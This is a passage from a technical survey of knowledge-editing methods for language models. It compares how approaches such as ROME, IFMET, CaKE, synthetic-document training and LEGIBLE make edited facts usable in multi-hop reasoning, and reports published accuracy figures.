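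### Describing why the fact changed

Liu, Yu and colleagues still edit the weights, but they use a description of an event instead of a bare fact. For Ann, the description might be that she resigned from Acme, which is staying in Lyon, and joined Bolt in Turin. The added detail makes clear which old beliefs to keep. They had GPT-3.5 write such descriptions for an existing set of invented facts, and found that models answered with more certainty when given the description than when given the fact alone.

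They developed a method called Self-Edit to put these events into the weights. The model writes questions about an event and answers them with the description in view. Fine-tuning then trains it to recite the description before answering, or to say "I don't know" if the description doesn't settle the question. With 100 edits, Self-Edit scored 0.517 on an automatic measure of how well answers agreed with the event, compared with 0.322 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.356 for the unedited model.

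For a single edit, putting the description in the prompt worked better than Self-Edit, scoring 0.739 against 0.523. With 59 descriptions, the most that fitted in the prompt, prompting did slightly worse than Self-Edit. Because Self-Edit trains the model to recite the event before answering, its answers don't show that the model can combine the new fact with others in a single forward pass.

The edited model was also poor at recognising which questions the event left open. Its F1 score was about 0.3 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of these questions it identified with how often it was right when it answered "I don't know". The event descriptions can also be incomplete. If one leaves out whether Ann kept a part-time job at Acme, the engineer still has to decide.

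### Training on the consequences

An engineer can include Ann's new city in the training data rather than rely on the model to work it out. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had the model itself generate such consequences. Given "Ann works at Bolt", the model might use the stored fact that Bolt is in Turin to generate "Ann works in Turin". The method discards statements inconsistent with the edit, then fine-tunes the model on the new fact and its implications.

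The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE questions for Llama 2 with seven billion weights.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Deductive closure training | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

The method also helped with the reversal curse. After training on who someone's parent is, the model named that parent's child in 48.3% of cases, compared with 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was much smaller for descriptions such as "the ninth Chancellor of Germany".

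Akyürek and colleagues generated only one layer of implications, and the model can generate false ones. Each implication that the model memorises also becomes part of its belief base, so if Ann changes employer again, "Ann works in Turin" can remain after the next edit. Unlike a derived belief, it wouldn't drop out automatically and would stay in the weights until someone found and corrected it.

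PropMEND, the method of Liu, Durrett and Choi, takes only the new fact as input when it makes an edit. It uses a hypernetwork, a second network that changes the update Δ*W* that ordinary training would make to the weights *W*. The hypernetwork learns from many practice edits, each with *P* questions *q*ᵢ about consequences and their answers *a*ᵢ. It learns to minimise

*L* = −(1/*P*) Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ; *W* + Δ*W*)

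along with a penalty for changing unrelated answers. The older MEND method used rewordings of the edited fact instead of questions about its consequences. This difference was crucial. When Liu, Durrett and Choi went back to rewordings, accuracy in one version of their test dropped from 56.7% to 10.6%.

PropMEND scored 22.4% on RippleEdits questions whose answers don't appear in the edit, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. The next best method that changes the weights scored 12.7%. These figures are low partly because the model has only a billion weights and hasn't stored many of the other facts involved.

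Liu, Durrett and Choi therefore built a second test that links fictional people and companies to well-known real-world entities. For example, a model might learn that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States and then have to name the currency of his country of birth. PropMEND got 64.0% right when its hypernetwork had been trained on the same real-world entities and relations. When both were new to the hypernetwork, accuracy dropped to 17.7%, while putting the fact in the prompt still gave 51.9%. A larger hypernetwork with more training data reached 98.5% on familiar entities and relations but only 17.8% on new ones.

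If PropMEND had made the new fact generally usable as a premise, the relation that comes next should not matter much. The steep drop suggests that the hypernetwork mostly learns to insert the kinds of conclusions it was trained on. Once trained, it is fairly fast to run. Fifty edits added 102 seconds to the time taken by the test questions alone, compared with 1,442 seconds for updating all the weights in the ordinary way. But the larger hypernetwork has 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edits, and the researchers tested only one edit at a time.

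Gao and colleagues instead train the model to use the new fact while solving problems. Gemini 3 first writes a background story about the change. The model being trained then writes questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step. One copy of that model, the teacher, answers with the story in its context, and a second copy learns to give the same answers, usually without the story.

A test of the background-story method used realistic changes, such as new chief executives, with fictional people in the new roles. After this training, Qwen3-32B answered 93.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly without written reasoning, compared with 88.7% after similar training on direct questions about the new facts and 4.3% after edits with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME and MEMIT. On questions that needed two or three new facts, the background-story method scored 71.9%, compared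 with 62.5% for training on direct questions.

The high score for direct questions suggests that many of the multi-hop questions had the edited word as their final answer. The model can't know anything about a fictional chief executive beyond what the story contains, so few questions can use such a person as an intermediate step. On MQuAKE's invented changes, where the new entities are real, the method improved on the best alternative by an average of 90%.

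The self-distillation in Shi's comparison is a version of Gao and colleagues' method, and on bridge questions it did only slightly better than plain fine-tuning. Shi used much smaller models and about five practice questions per edit, and doesn't mention background stories, so this isn't a full test of the method. But it shows that practising with multi-hop questions isn't always enough to make a new fact usable.

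### Synthetic documents and belief depth

The most thorough way to add a fact together with its consequences is to train the model on many documents that treat the fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with a description of a world in which an invented fact is true. The description settles consequences that the fact alone leaves open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and another model trains on them. For each fact, the researchers used 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document, the trained model tended to bring up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

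Slocum and colleagues also proposed three tests of what they call belief depth:

- *Generality*: does the model use the fact in tasks that don't mention it? After learning that cakes bake at 450°F, it might have to write code for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- *Robustness*: does it keep to the fact when told to look for errors, or when another model argues against it?
- *Internal representation*: do its hidden states for the fact resemble those for true statements?

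Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Models trained on synthetic documents usually used the fact in related tasks and kept to it when challenged. Models given the fact in their prompt also used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting only one aspect or consequence of a fact.

Synthetic documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason did little to weaken its implanted beliefs.

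The third test used probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. Simple probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true. Stricter probes, trained on examples that included other implanted facts, identified most of the false ones. They missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ends and three of the five dated before. Even when a probe recognises an implanted fact, the model may still believe it. The probe may be detecting the style of the documents used to implant the fact, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did.

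Ann's new job would be an easy case, because nothing in general knowledge makes it implausible. But 40,000 documents are a lot for one change of employer, and many of them would probably mention Turin. The tests of belief depth also let the model write at length, so a model that passes them may store Ann's new city, derive it or do both. The tests don't show whether the city would change if someone later edited her employer again.

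## At which layers should a changed fact be written?

Suppose Ann works at Acme, which moves from Lyon to Turin, and an engineer edits the model to match. The model may then answer "Turin" when someone asks where Acme is, but still answer "Lyon" when someone asks for the city of Ann's employer. One possible reason is that the network looks up Acme's location in early layers for one question and in later layers for the other, while many editing methods change only a few layers.

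### ROME and the MLP as a store of facts

The standard example of such a method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test a hypothesis about where transformers store facts. They first used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. Corrupting the subject of a prompt lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLP blocks mattered much more than the attention blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

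ROME treats the second weight matrix *W* of an MLP block as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the pattern of activity inside the block when the model reads a name such as "Acme". The value *Wk* is what the block then adds to the hidden state. To edit Acme's location, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes a key *k*\* for Acme by averaging over 50 short random texts that end in "Acme".
2. It searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model complete "Acme is in" with "Turin", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Acme is a".
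3. It changes *W* so that *k*\* now yields *v*\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*C* describes how keys vary together in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. Put in words, the new matrix does what the old one did and also adds the missing part of the value, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, to the extent that the incoming key resembles Acme's. For any key *k*, the output becomes

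*Ŵk* = *Wk* + *s*(*k*) · (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where *s*(*k*) = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

For Acme's own key, *s* is 1 and the output is exactly *v*\*. For an unrelated key, *s* is close to 0 and the output barely changes. If a different wording produces a key with an *s* of 0.5, the edit applies at half strength. If another company has a similar key, part of Acme's location change applies to that company too.

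This works well for direct questions. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of rewordings. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more probable in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. Each edit works in only one direction, so changing both "Ann runs Acme" and "Acme is run by Ann" takes two edits.

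### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer from tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several depths. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were very slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers there was almost no relationship between tracing results and edit success.

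The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Much of that variation is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in all the other layers tested. Tracing was hardly more useful with other editing methods, or when the goal was to strengthen or erase a fact instead of replacing it.

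Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Every block adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition from one block can outweigh the others. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

This seems roughly true for direct questions. But the prompts in these tests named the subject of the edited fact, and the model only had to produce the new object by its last layer. In a two-hop question, the model has to retrieve the first fact early enough for later layers to use it in retrieving the second.

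### Why two hops need two depths

The question "In which city is Ann's employer?" doesn't name the employer, Acme. An edit to Acme's location in layer 5 takes effect only when something resembling Acme's key reaches that layer, and the network may not have identified Acme by then. The edit would have to be in a layer that runs after the network has identified Acme, the bridge entity.

A change of employer needs an early edit instead. If Ann moves to Bolt, an early edit makes Bolt available in time for later layers to supply its city. An edit in layer 20 may make Bolt available only after those layers have run. Neither depth suits every question, because some questions use "Acme is in Lyon" as the second step and others use it as the first.

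In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the second lookup in GPT-J. At the last token of two-hop prompts, the logit lens showed the bridge entity most strongly in layers 15–17 and the answer in layers 21–24. When a prompt named the entity directly, they saw no such peak before the answer. They also altered the last token's hidden state to make the bridge entity less prominent. In layers 17–19, this lowered the probability of the right answer, but doing the same to an unrelated word had no significant effect.

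A similar test on the MLP blocks alone pointed to layers 17–21, and a repeat on Llama 2 also pointed to the deeper blocks. The MLP test is less convincing than the one on hidden states. The researchers altered a block's output and measured the effect in that same output, so the result doesn't directly show that the block used the bridge entity to find the answer.

Not all models follow this pattern. Zahedi and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, swapping the bridge entity at the last word rarely changed the answer, but swapping it at the city's name usually did. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) replaced the bridge entity's representation at the last token, and the answer changed to match in 85% of cases in Llama 3 and 97% in Qwen2.5. They copied in hidden states, which may have contained more than the entity, so the different methods may explain part of the difference in results.

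The exact layers vary too. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Large, the MLP blocks that mattered most for two-hop questions were in layers 0–10, with another cluster in layers 17–22. *ACE* (2025), which describes another editing method, reports that the relevant layers differ between GPT-J and Qwen3-8B and also change with the subject matter.

### The same edit as first hop and second hop

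Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested whether early edits fail where this account predicts. They used PMET, a relative of ROME, to edit layers 3–8 of GPT-J. The edited model correctly answered 64.3% of two-hop questions when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. Before editing, the model had correctly answered 50.6% and 41.7% of the original versions, so the second group wasn't simply much harder.

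Fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern, doing well when the edited word is the answer and badly when it is only the bridge. Shi found that models edited with AlphaEdit, which also edits early layers, answered 46–53% of the questions in which the new entity was the bridge, clearly more than fine-tuned models did. But they answered only 2–12% of those in which the *subject* of the edited fact was the bridge. An AlphaEdit change depends on the model processing the subject's name, which doesn't appear in these questions.

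In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers. They asked 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. The last column, from a separate test of 100 edits, gives the share of similar subjects for which the model still preferred the old, correct answer.

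| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first hop edited | Two-hop accuracy, second hop edited | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5 and 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| 5, 10 and 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

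With a single edit, the two accuracies move in opposite directions as the edit gets deeper, as the account predicts. Even the best second-hop accuracy is low, partly because deep ROME edits fail even on direct questions when the wording is new. For the facts used as second hops, accuracy on reworded direct questions fell from 79.7% with edits at layer 5 to 28.1% at layer 20. He and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a subject's key in the original wording and its key in a new wording fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Under ROME's formula, an edit generally has a weaker effect when the keys are less similar.

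If we allow for this, the effect of depth is larger than it appears in the table. Accuracy on two-hop questions was more than a third of the accuracy on reworded direct questions at layer 20, but about a twentieth at layer 5.

### Writing the same fact six times

He and colleagues propose a remedy called redundant editing, which writes the changed fact into several layers because nobody knows in advance whether a question will use it in the first or second reasoning step. With six copies, average two-hop accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%.

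The whole gain came from questions in which the edited fact was second. On the others, accuracy fell by five points, although the model now gave the new fact for 97.5% of reworded direct questions. The extra copies made the new bridge entity so prominent that the model often gave it as the final answer, as if it had answered "Bolt" when asked for the city of Ann's employer. Among questions that the model would get right with the new bridge entity excluded from its possible answers, it gave that entity instead 29.8% of the time after one edit at layer 5, and 55.8% after six edits. The rate in the unedited model was 3.2%.

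The copies also damage other facts. He and colleagues computed each of the six edits separately on the original model, so each was meant to be strong enough alone, and then combined them. If another company's key has an *s* of 0.3, one edit gives that company 30% of the push towards "Turin". Six edits give it roughly 180%, more than Acme itself would get from one. Real layers interact in more complicated ways, but this may be why specificity fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. The generated text also became much more repetitive.

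This casts doubt on the 39.8% for second hops. In those questions the edited word is the right answer, so a model that prefers "Turin" for most similar companies will sometimes be right without identifying Ann's employer. After six edits, the model's accuracy on the unedited first facts fell from 74.9% to 50.1%, which also suggests that the new answers were spilling over. Some of the improvement may be real composition, but He and colleagues' figures don't separate it from this spillover.

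Compromising by writing the fact at both an early layer (5) and a late one (20) raised the average by less than a point, probably because new wordings rarely activated the late copy.

### IFMET and CaKE

Zhang, Li and colleagues designed IFMET to make a different edit at each of the two depths. It first edits layers 3–8 of GPT-J in the usual way, with a prompt such as "Acme is in". It then edits layers 16–20 with a two-hop prompt, such as "The city of Ann's employer is", and attaches the change to the last token of the prompt instead of the subject's name. The second edit therefore uses a key that the network produces when it has derived the bridge entity. The researchers built the two-hop prompts by searching Wikidata for facts that lead to the edited subject.

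On 3,000 MQuAKE chains, IFMET answered 23.0% of the multi-hop questions without written reasoning, compared with 11.2% for PMET alone. More than half of the gain came from chains with the edited facts at the end, where accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. With the edited facts at the start, it rose from 12.1% to 20.2%. With a chain of thought, IFMET answered 31.0% of all the questions and PMET 17.0%. In a smaller test, IFMET lowered specificity from 78.6% to 69.9%, and an edit took about twice as long.

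The second stage teaches the model to answer two-hop questions, so some of this gain may come from storing new conclusions. If the engineer edits with "The city of Ann's employer is Turin", a right answer to that question is weak evidence that the model derived it. A better test is to ask for the city of Ben's employer when Ben also works at Acme. The prompts used the same types of relation as MQuAKE, which makes it harder to know how well the edits would work for other types.

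CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) trains small additions to the weights in every layer, instead of choosing particular layers, and relies on the training examples to put the new fact where it is needed. Yao and colleagues took this approach because they found that early and late editing methods have opposite weaknesses. In Llama 3 8B, ROME, an early method, scored 16.7% when the edited fact came first and 7.8% when it came second. WISE, which adds new weights in a late layer and switches them on when a question seems to concern the edited fact, scored 49.9% and 67.4%.

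Another language model writes these examples, which link the new fact to invented details. To make the fact available in late layers, it might write that one company has a red logo, another a blue one and Acme a green one, then ask for the city of the company with the green logo. To give practice in using the fact in early layers, it might write that a book describes Turin on page 6 and Geneva on page 72, then ask which page describes Acme's city. The details are arbitrary, so the model being trained can't learn the answers to the test questions from them.

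| Method, on Llama 3 8B | MQuAKE, invented changes | MQuAKE, real changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| IFMET, as reimplemented by Yao and colleagues | 23.2% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 27.6% | 66.0% |
| CaKE | 57.3% | 81.4% |

CaKE left scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge almost unchanged, but these tests would not detect damage to closely related facts. When Shi asked CaKE-edited models about other subjects with the same relation, they got right only 25–39% of the questions they had answered correctly before the edit, compared with at least 93% after AlphaEdit. A model edited with CaKE to give Acme's new city may therefore no longer give the right city for many other companies.

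### One fact with several entries

In logic, a belief base is a set, so adding a sentence twice has the same effect as adding it once. But if a network stores copies of a fact at different depths, an engineer can change one and miss another. After an edit at an early layer, the model would use "Acme is in Turin" for direct questions and "Acme is in Lyon" for questions about Ann's employer. The edit changes *B*₁, the facts the model can use as a first hop, but leaves the old fact in *B*₂, those it can use as a second.

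Tests of edits to early layers fit this description. After PMET edits, GPT-J still gave the old answer to 41.9% of the questions whose reasoning chain ended with an edited fact. Adding IFMET's second stage reduced this to 24.3%. Old answers also persist in a weaker form. He et al. found that the original answer was still among the ten most likely tokens after an edit in 46% of cases.

However, these results don't prove that the network holds complete, separate copies. The measurements of memory in small transformers suggested two copies, but not conclusively. If Hase and colleagues are right that one layer can override another, a fact may be spread over many layers, each adding a little to the answer. Different questions would then draw on different layers' contributions. Either way, we can speak of a single entry for "Acme is in Lyon" as long as every route gives the same answer. If an edit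 changes only some routes, the model no longer has one belief about where Acme is, and anyone listing its facts would have to specify which questions each version applies to.

### Is the right depth enough?

Balesni and colleagues put two new facts at the right depths in Llama 3 for the model to combine them, but it still answered at chance. This suggests that layer order is not the only obstacle to composition. They also point out that a model may store some facts more than once, in which case more than half of the pairs should have been in a usable order without any intervention.

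That experiment does not test IFMET directly, because IFMET edits one fact in a chain that otherwise uses knowledge from pretraining. But IFMET's own control tests lead to a similar conclusion. On a subset of MQuAKE, PMET scored 15.9% and the full IFMET method scored 28.4%. The table shows the results of changing one part of IFMET's second stage.

| Second stage of the edit | Multi-hop accuracy |
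|---|---|
| Deep layers, two-hop prompt, last token (the full method) | 28.4% |
| Deep layers, two-hop prompt, but attached to the subject | 18.1% |
| Deep layers, last token, but with a one-hop prompt | 17.7% |
| Two-hop prompt, but in shallow layers | 15.1% |

Writing the fact into deeper layers barely helped unless the prompt and position also matched the way the network answers a two-hop question. ROME's formula suggests that this is because an edit is triggered by a particular key. The key the model produces when it reads "Acme" may be quite different from the one it produces after inferring Acme from "Ann's employer". If so, an edit made with the first key will have little effect on the two-hop question, even in the right layer.

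Depth still matters, since the two-hop prompt was useless in shallow layers. Shi inserted the correct bridge entity into two-hop questions at different depths in an unedited model. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5, this helped most in layers 2–10 and failed in late ones. An edit to Ann's employer therefore has to make Bolt available fairly early. But models edited with plain fine-tuning or CaKE, which can both change every layer, still answer only about 30% of the questions in which the new entity is just the bridge.

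## In what form must a changed fact be written for the model to reason with it?

Fine-tuning can change every layer of a network, so the wrong depth alone can't explain why a fine-tuned fact so rarely works as an intermediate step in reasoning. In November 2026, Shi proposed that the problem is the form of the new fact. Fine-tuning on "Ann works at Bolt" trains the model to produce the word "Bolt" after certain text. But to answer "In which city is Ann's employer?", the model needs a hidden state at "Ann's employer" that resembles its state when it reads the name "Bolt", because its later layers learned to get from Bolt to Turin by starting from that kind of state.

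Balesni and colleagues had already suspected a mismatch of this sort. Shi measured it in edited models and built a training method around it.

### A word to say and an entity to read

After plain fine-tuning, Shi's three models answered only about 30% of the 213 MQuAKE questions in which the new entity served only as the bridge between two facts. Missing facts can't explain this, because the models recalled 97–100% of the new facts after the edits, and the original models already recalled 86–91% of the second facts. A general inability to chain two facts can't explain it either, since the unedited models answered just over half of the same chains with the original facts.

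Shi then looked for the layers at which the model uses the bridge. In the unedited Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, blocking all attention to the bridge phrase from layer 24 onwards preserved 99% of the right answers, while blocking it from layer 22 onwards preserved 86%. So the model still uses information from the phrase in fairly late layers, although inserting an entity there only helps if it is done at a much earlier layer. Across the three models, blocking attention from early layers onwards removed only 40–48% of the right answers. The model may have stored the rest or reached them through other words in the question.

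To see what fine-tuning does to the bridge, Shi compared the edited model's hidden state at the bridge phrase in the test question with the original model's hidden state when it read the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". The squared distance between the two states, divided by the squared length of the second, is 0 if they are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median rose from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. The bridge state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. In most cases, the later layers therefore still received a state more like the old entity's, even though the model gave the new fact when asked for it.

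Replacing that one state with the original model's state for the new entity restored much of the composition in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 (to 35–45%) and Qwen3 (to 45–51%). Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the replacement doesn't help merely by disturbing the network.

The same replacement also raised unedited models' accuracy on their own facts, from 51% to 68% in Qwen2.5, from 43% to 57% in Llama 3 and from 45% to 58% in Qwen3. Pretraining, like editing, apparently leaves many facts in a form that is hard to use as a first hop.

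Small networks can also produce a name without being able to use it. Ye and colleagues took the hidden state for a bridge entity from a fact that had never appeared in a two-hop training question, inserted it into another question, and let the remaining layers run. The network output the entity's name in 98.6% of cases, at a stage of training when it still failed two-hop questions that began with such facts.

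### The LEGIBLE loss

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

*L* = *L*_LM + *w* · (*L*_read + *L*_keep)

The first term, *L*_LM, is the usual next-word prediction error, computed here on "Ann works at Bolt" and six rewordings. It trains the model to state the fact.

The second term works on the bridge. The model itself supplies descriptions such as "the employer of Ann" and "Ann's employer". The original model also reads "This is about Bolt", and its hidden state at "Bolt" becomes the target, *e*(Bolt). If *h* is the edited model's state at the end of a description, in the same layer, then

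*L*_read = ‖*h*(Ann's employer) − *e*(Bolt)‖² / ‖*e*(Bolt)‖²

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the target was (3, 4), and the state at "Ann's employer" was (4, 1). The squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10 and the squared length of the target is 25, so the term is 10/25 = 0.4. If training moves the state to (3, 3), the term falls to 0.04. Shi applies the term at the layer where the network stops using the bridge, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5, 18 in Llama 3 and 26 in Qwen3.

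The third term, *L*_keep, is the same measure for three other people, with the original model's state as the target. It helps keep the state for "Ben's employer" the same while the state for "Ann's employer" changes. In an early version of the method, Qwen2.5 preserved 32% of similar facts without this term and 47% with it.

The weight *w* is 3. None of the training questions chains two facts, and the method never trains on Ann's new city.

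One test edit makes Portugal the country where gelato originated. When Shi asked for the capital of gelato's country of origin, the fine-tuned model and the CaKE model answered "Rome", and the LEGIBLE model answered "Lisbon". Another edit makes the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia", the CaKE model "Russian" and the LEGIBLE model "Latvian".

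### Better than the model's own knowledge

The table gives accuracy on the 213 bridge questions, then the share of facts with the same relation but a different subject that the model still got right after an edit.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge questions, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Bridge questions, fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Bridge questions, LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |
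| Similar facts preserved, fine-tuning | 42% | 26% | 33% |
| Similar facts preserved, LEGIBLE | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| Similar facts preserved, AlphaEdit | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The models thus combined their new facts more often than their old ones, which is less surprising given how much the replaced states had helped unedited models.

The scoring is generous because it accepts a right answer anywhere in a short output, for either of two wordings of the question. A stricter score requires the answer in the first clause and rejects outputs that also name the bridge or the old answer. It lowers the score for LEGIBLE to 45–53%, but also lowers the score for the models' own knowledge to 30–37% and for fine-tuning to 11–21%. Familiar wording doesn't explain the gain either, because LEGIBLE did about as well on the roughly three quarters of questions that didn't contain a training description word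 for word.

Shi also used a test in which 20 facts at a time link fictional people to real things. Balesni and colleagues had found only weak composition on it. Llama 3 answered 17% of the two-hop questions correctly after fine-tuning and 49% after LEGIBLE. It answered 67% correctly when the question named the real thing directly, which is roughly the upper limit for the two-hop questions. Qwen2.5 rose from 11% to 41%. With the two extra losses that Balesni and colleagues had proposed, neither model scored above 22%.

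### Other targets for the same state

LEGIBLE might work just because it trains the bridge phrase, regardless of the target. To check this, Shi changed only the target and kept the layer, the weight and the third term fixed.

| Target for the bridge state | Bridge questions right, range over three models |
|---|---|
| The original model's state on reading the new entity (LEGIBLE) | 62–71% |
| Its state just before it repeats a name it has just read | 49–67% |
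| Its state at the bridge when the prompt contains the new fact | 25–32% |
| The vector that stands for the name as an input word | 25–27% |
| The vector that makes the model output the name | 22–23% |
| Its state on reading an unrelated entity | 15–23% |

The vector that makes the model output "Bolt" did worse than plain fine-tuning, which is good evidence that the model represents a name it is about to output differently from one it has read. The second row shows that one state can contain both representations, since the state just before the model repeats "Bolt" also contains what the model encoded when it read the name. That state works nearly as well in Qwen2.5.

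The third row is more surprising, because models usually answer questions about a new fact's consequences better when the fact is in the prompt. Perhaps the later layers then take "Bolt" directly from the prompt, so the state at "Ann's employer" doesn't have to resemble "Bolt".

### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit is a useful comparison because its training never targets the bridge phrase. It writes a fact into early MLP blocks at the subject's name, close to where the model seems to keep its own facts about that subject. After this edit in Qwen2.5, the bridge phrase was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 68% of the layers that use it. The figure was 67% for a version of LEGIBLE with a very small weight, and models edited with the two methods answered almost the same share of the bridge questions, 53% and 51%. With LEGIBLE at its normal weight, the figures were 84% of the layers and 71%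 of the questions.

Across 18 methods and variants in Qwen2.5, this share of layers correlated with accuracy at 0.95, but many of them are variants of LEGIBLE with different weights or targets, so they aren't independent. A comparison within methods that don't target the entity's state is more convincing. With these methods, the model correctly answered 36–45% of questions where the bridge resembled the new entity in most of these layers, and 14–24% of the rest.

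AlphaEdit's success depends on which fact has changed. The table splits MQuAKE's two-hop questions accordingly, with ranges over the three models.

| What the engineer edits | AlphaEdit | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|
| First fact only (Ann moves to Bolt) | 30–58% | 61–80% |
| Second fact only (Acme moves to Turin) | 6–12% | 73–94% |
| Both facts | 2–10% | 85–89% |

Like other early edits, a change to Acme's location has little effect on a question that doesn't mention Acme. LEGIBLE's high scores in the last two rows are weak evidence about composition, because the answer in those rows is the edited word.

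AlphaEdit may be the better choice for an engineer who only has to change Ann's employer. The model composes the new fact with others less often than it does with LEGIBLE, but nearly all other people's employers stay unchanged, while LEGIBLE loses a third to a half of similar facts. In a development test, having LEGIBLE hold 30 subjects in place instead of three raised the share of similar facts preserved from 64% to 80% without reducing composition.

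### Is the missing ingredient practice?

Gao and colleagues see knowledge updating as a reasoning problem, so that a model has to practise using a new fact before it can reason with it. Their method is a form of context distillation, which *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) had already applied to editing facts. For a background story *c*, a question *q* and a response *r*, the method trains the student copy of the model to match the teacher copy, which has the story in its prompt, by minimising

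*D*_KL( *p*(*r* | *c*, *q*) ‖ *p*′(*r* | *q*) )

This is 0 when the student's probabilities *p*′ match the teacher's *p*. In practice the student is also given the story in a tenth of the examples.

Written reasoning can undo an edit if the new fact is implausible enough. After this training, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 89.0% of the multi-hop questions on MQuAKE's invented changes without written reasoning. The same kind of training on direct questions gave 36.0%. When the model trained only on answers and then had to reason in writing, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one case it recalled a person's new marriage, described it as fictional and went back to the old one. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well raised accuracy to 83.0%. With realistic changes, such as a new chief executive, written reasoning helped. Accuracy on questions that needed several new facts rose from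 71.9% to 99.0%, again after training on answers alone.

Shi's smaller models and different training may partly explain why self-distillation did much worse in that comparison. But Gao and colleagues' 89.0% is also an average over different kinds of question, including some whose answer is the edited word. Their practice questions also combine the new fact with facts the model had already learned about the new entity. If the answer to one of these questions is Ann's new city, the model can store the city instead of deriving it. A test on the same model, with bridge questions scored separately, is needed to tell how much each difference matters.

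A related explanation is that the training text is fixed. According to *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), ordinary training teaches new facts only as continuations of the passage that contains them, so the knowledge can remain tied to that context. The paper proposes a form of self-distillation in which the model generates its own text and learns from corrections by a copy of itself that has the passage in its prompt. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) also uses self-distillation, but it adds "Let's think step by step" to every test question, so its results don't show what the model can combine in a single forward pass.

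### Or is the fact in the wrong place?

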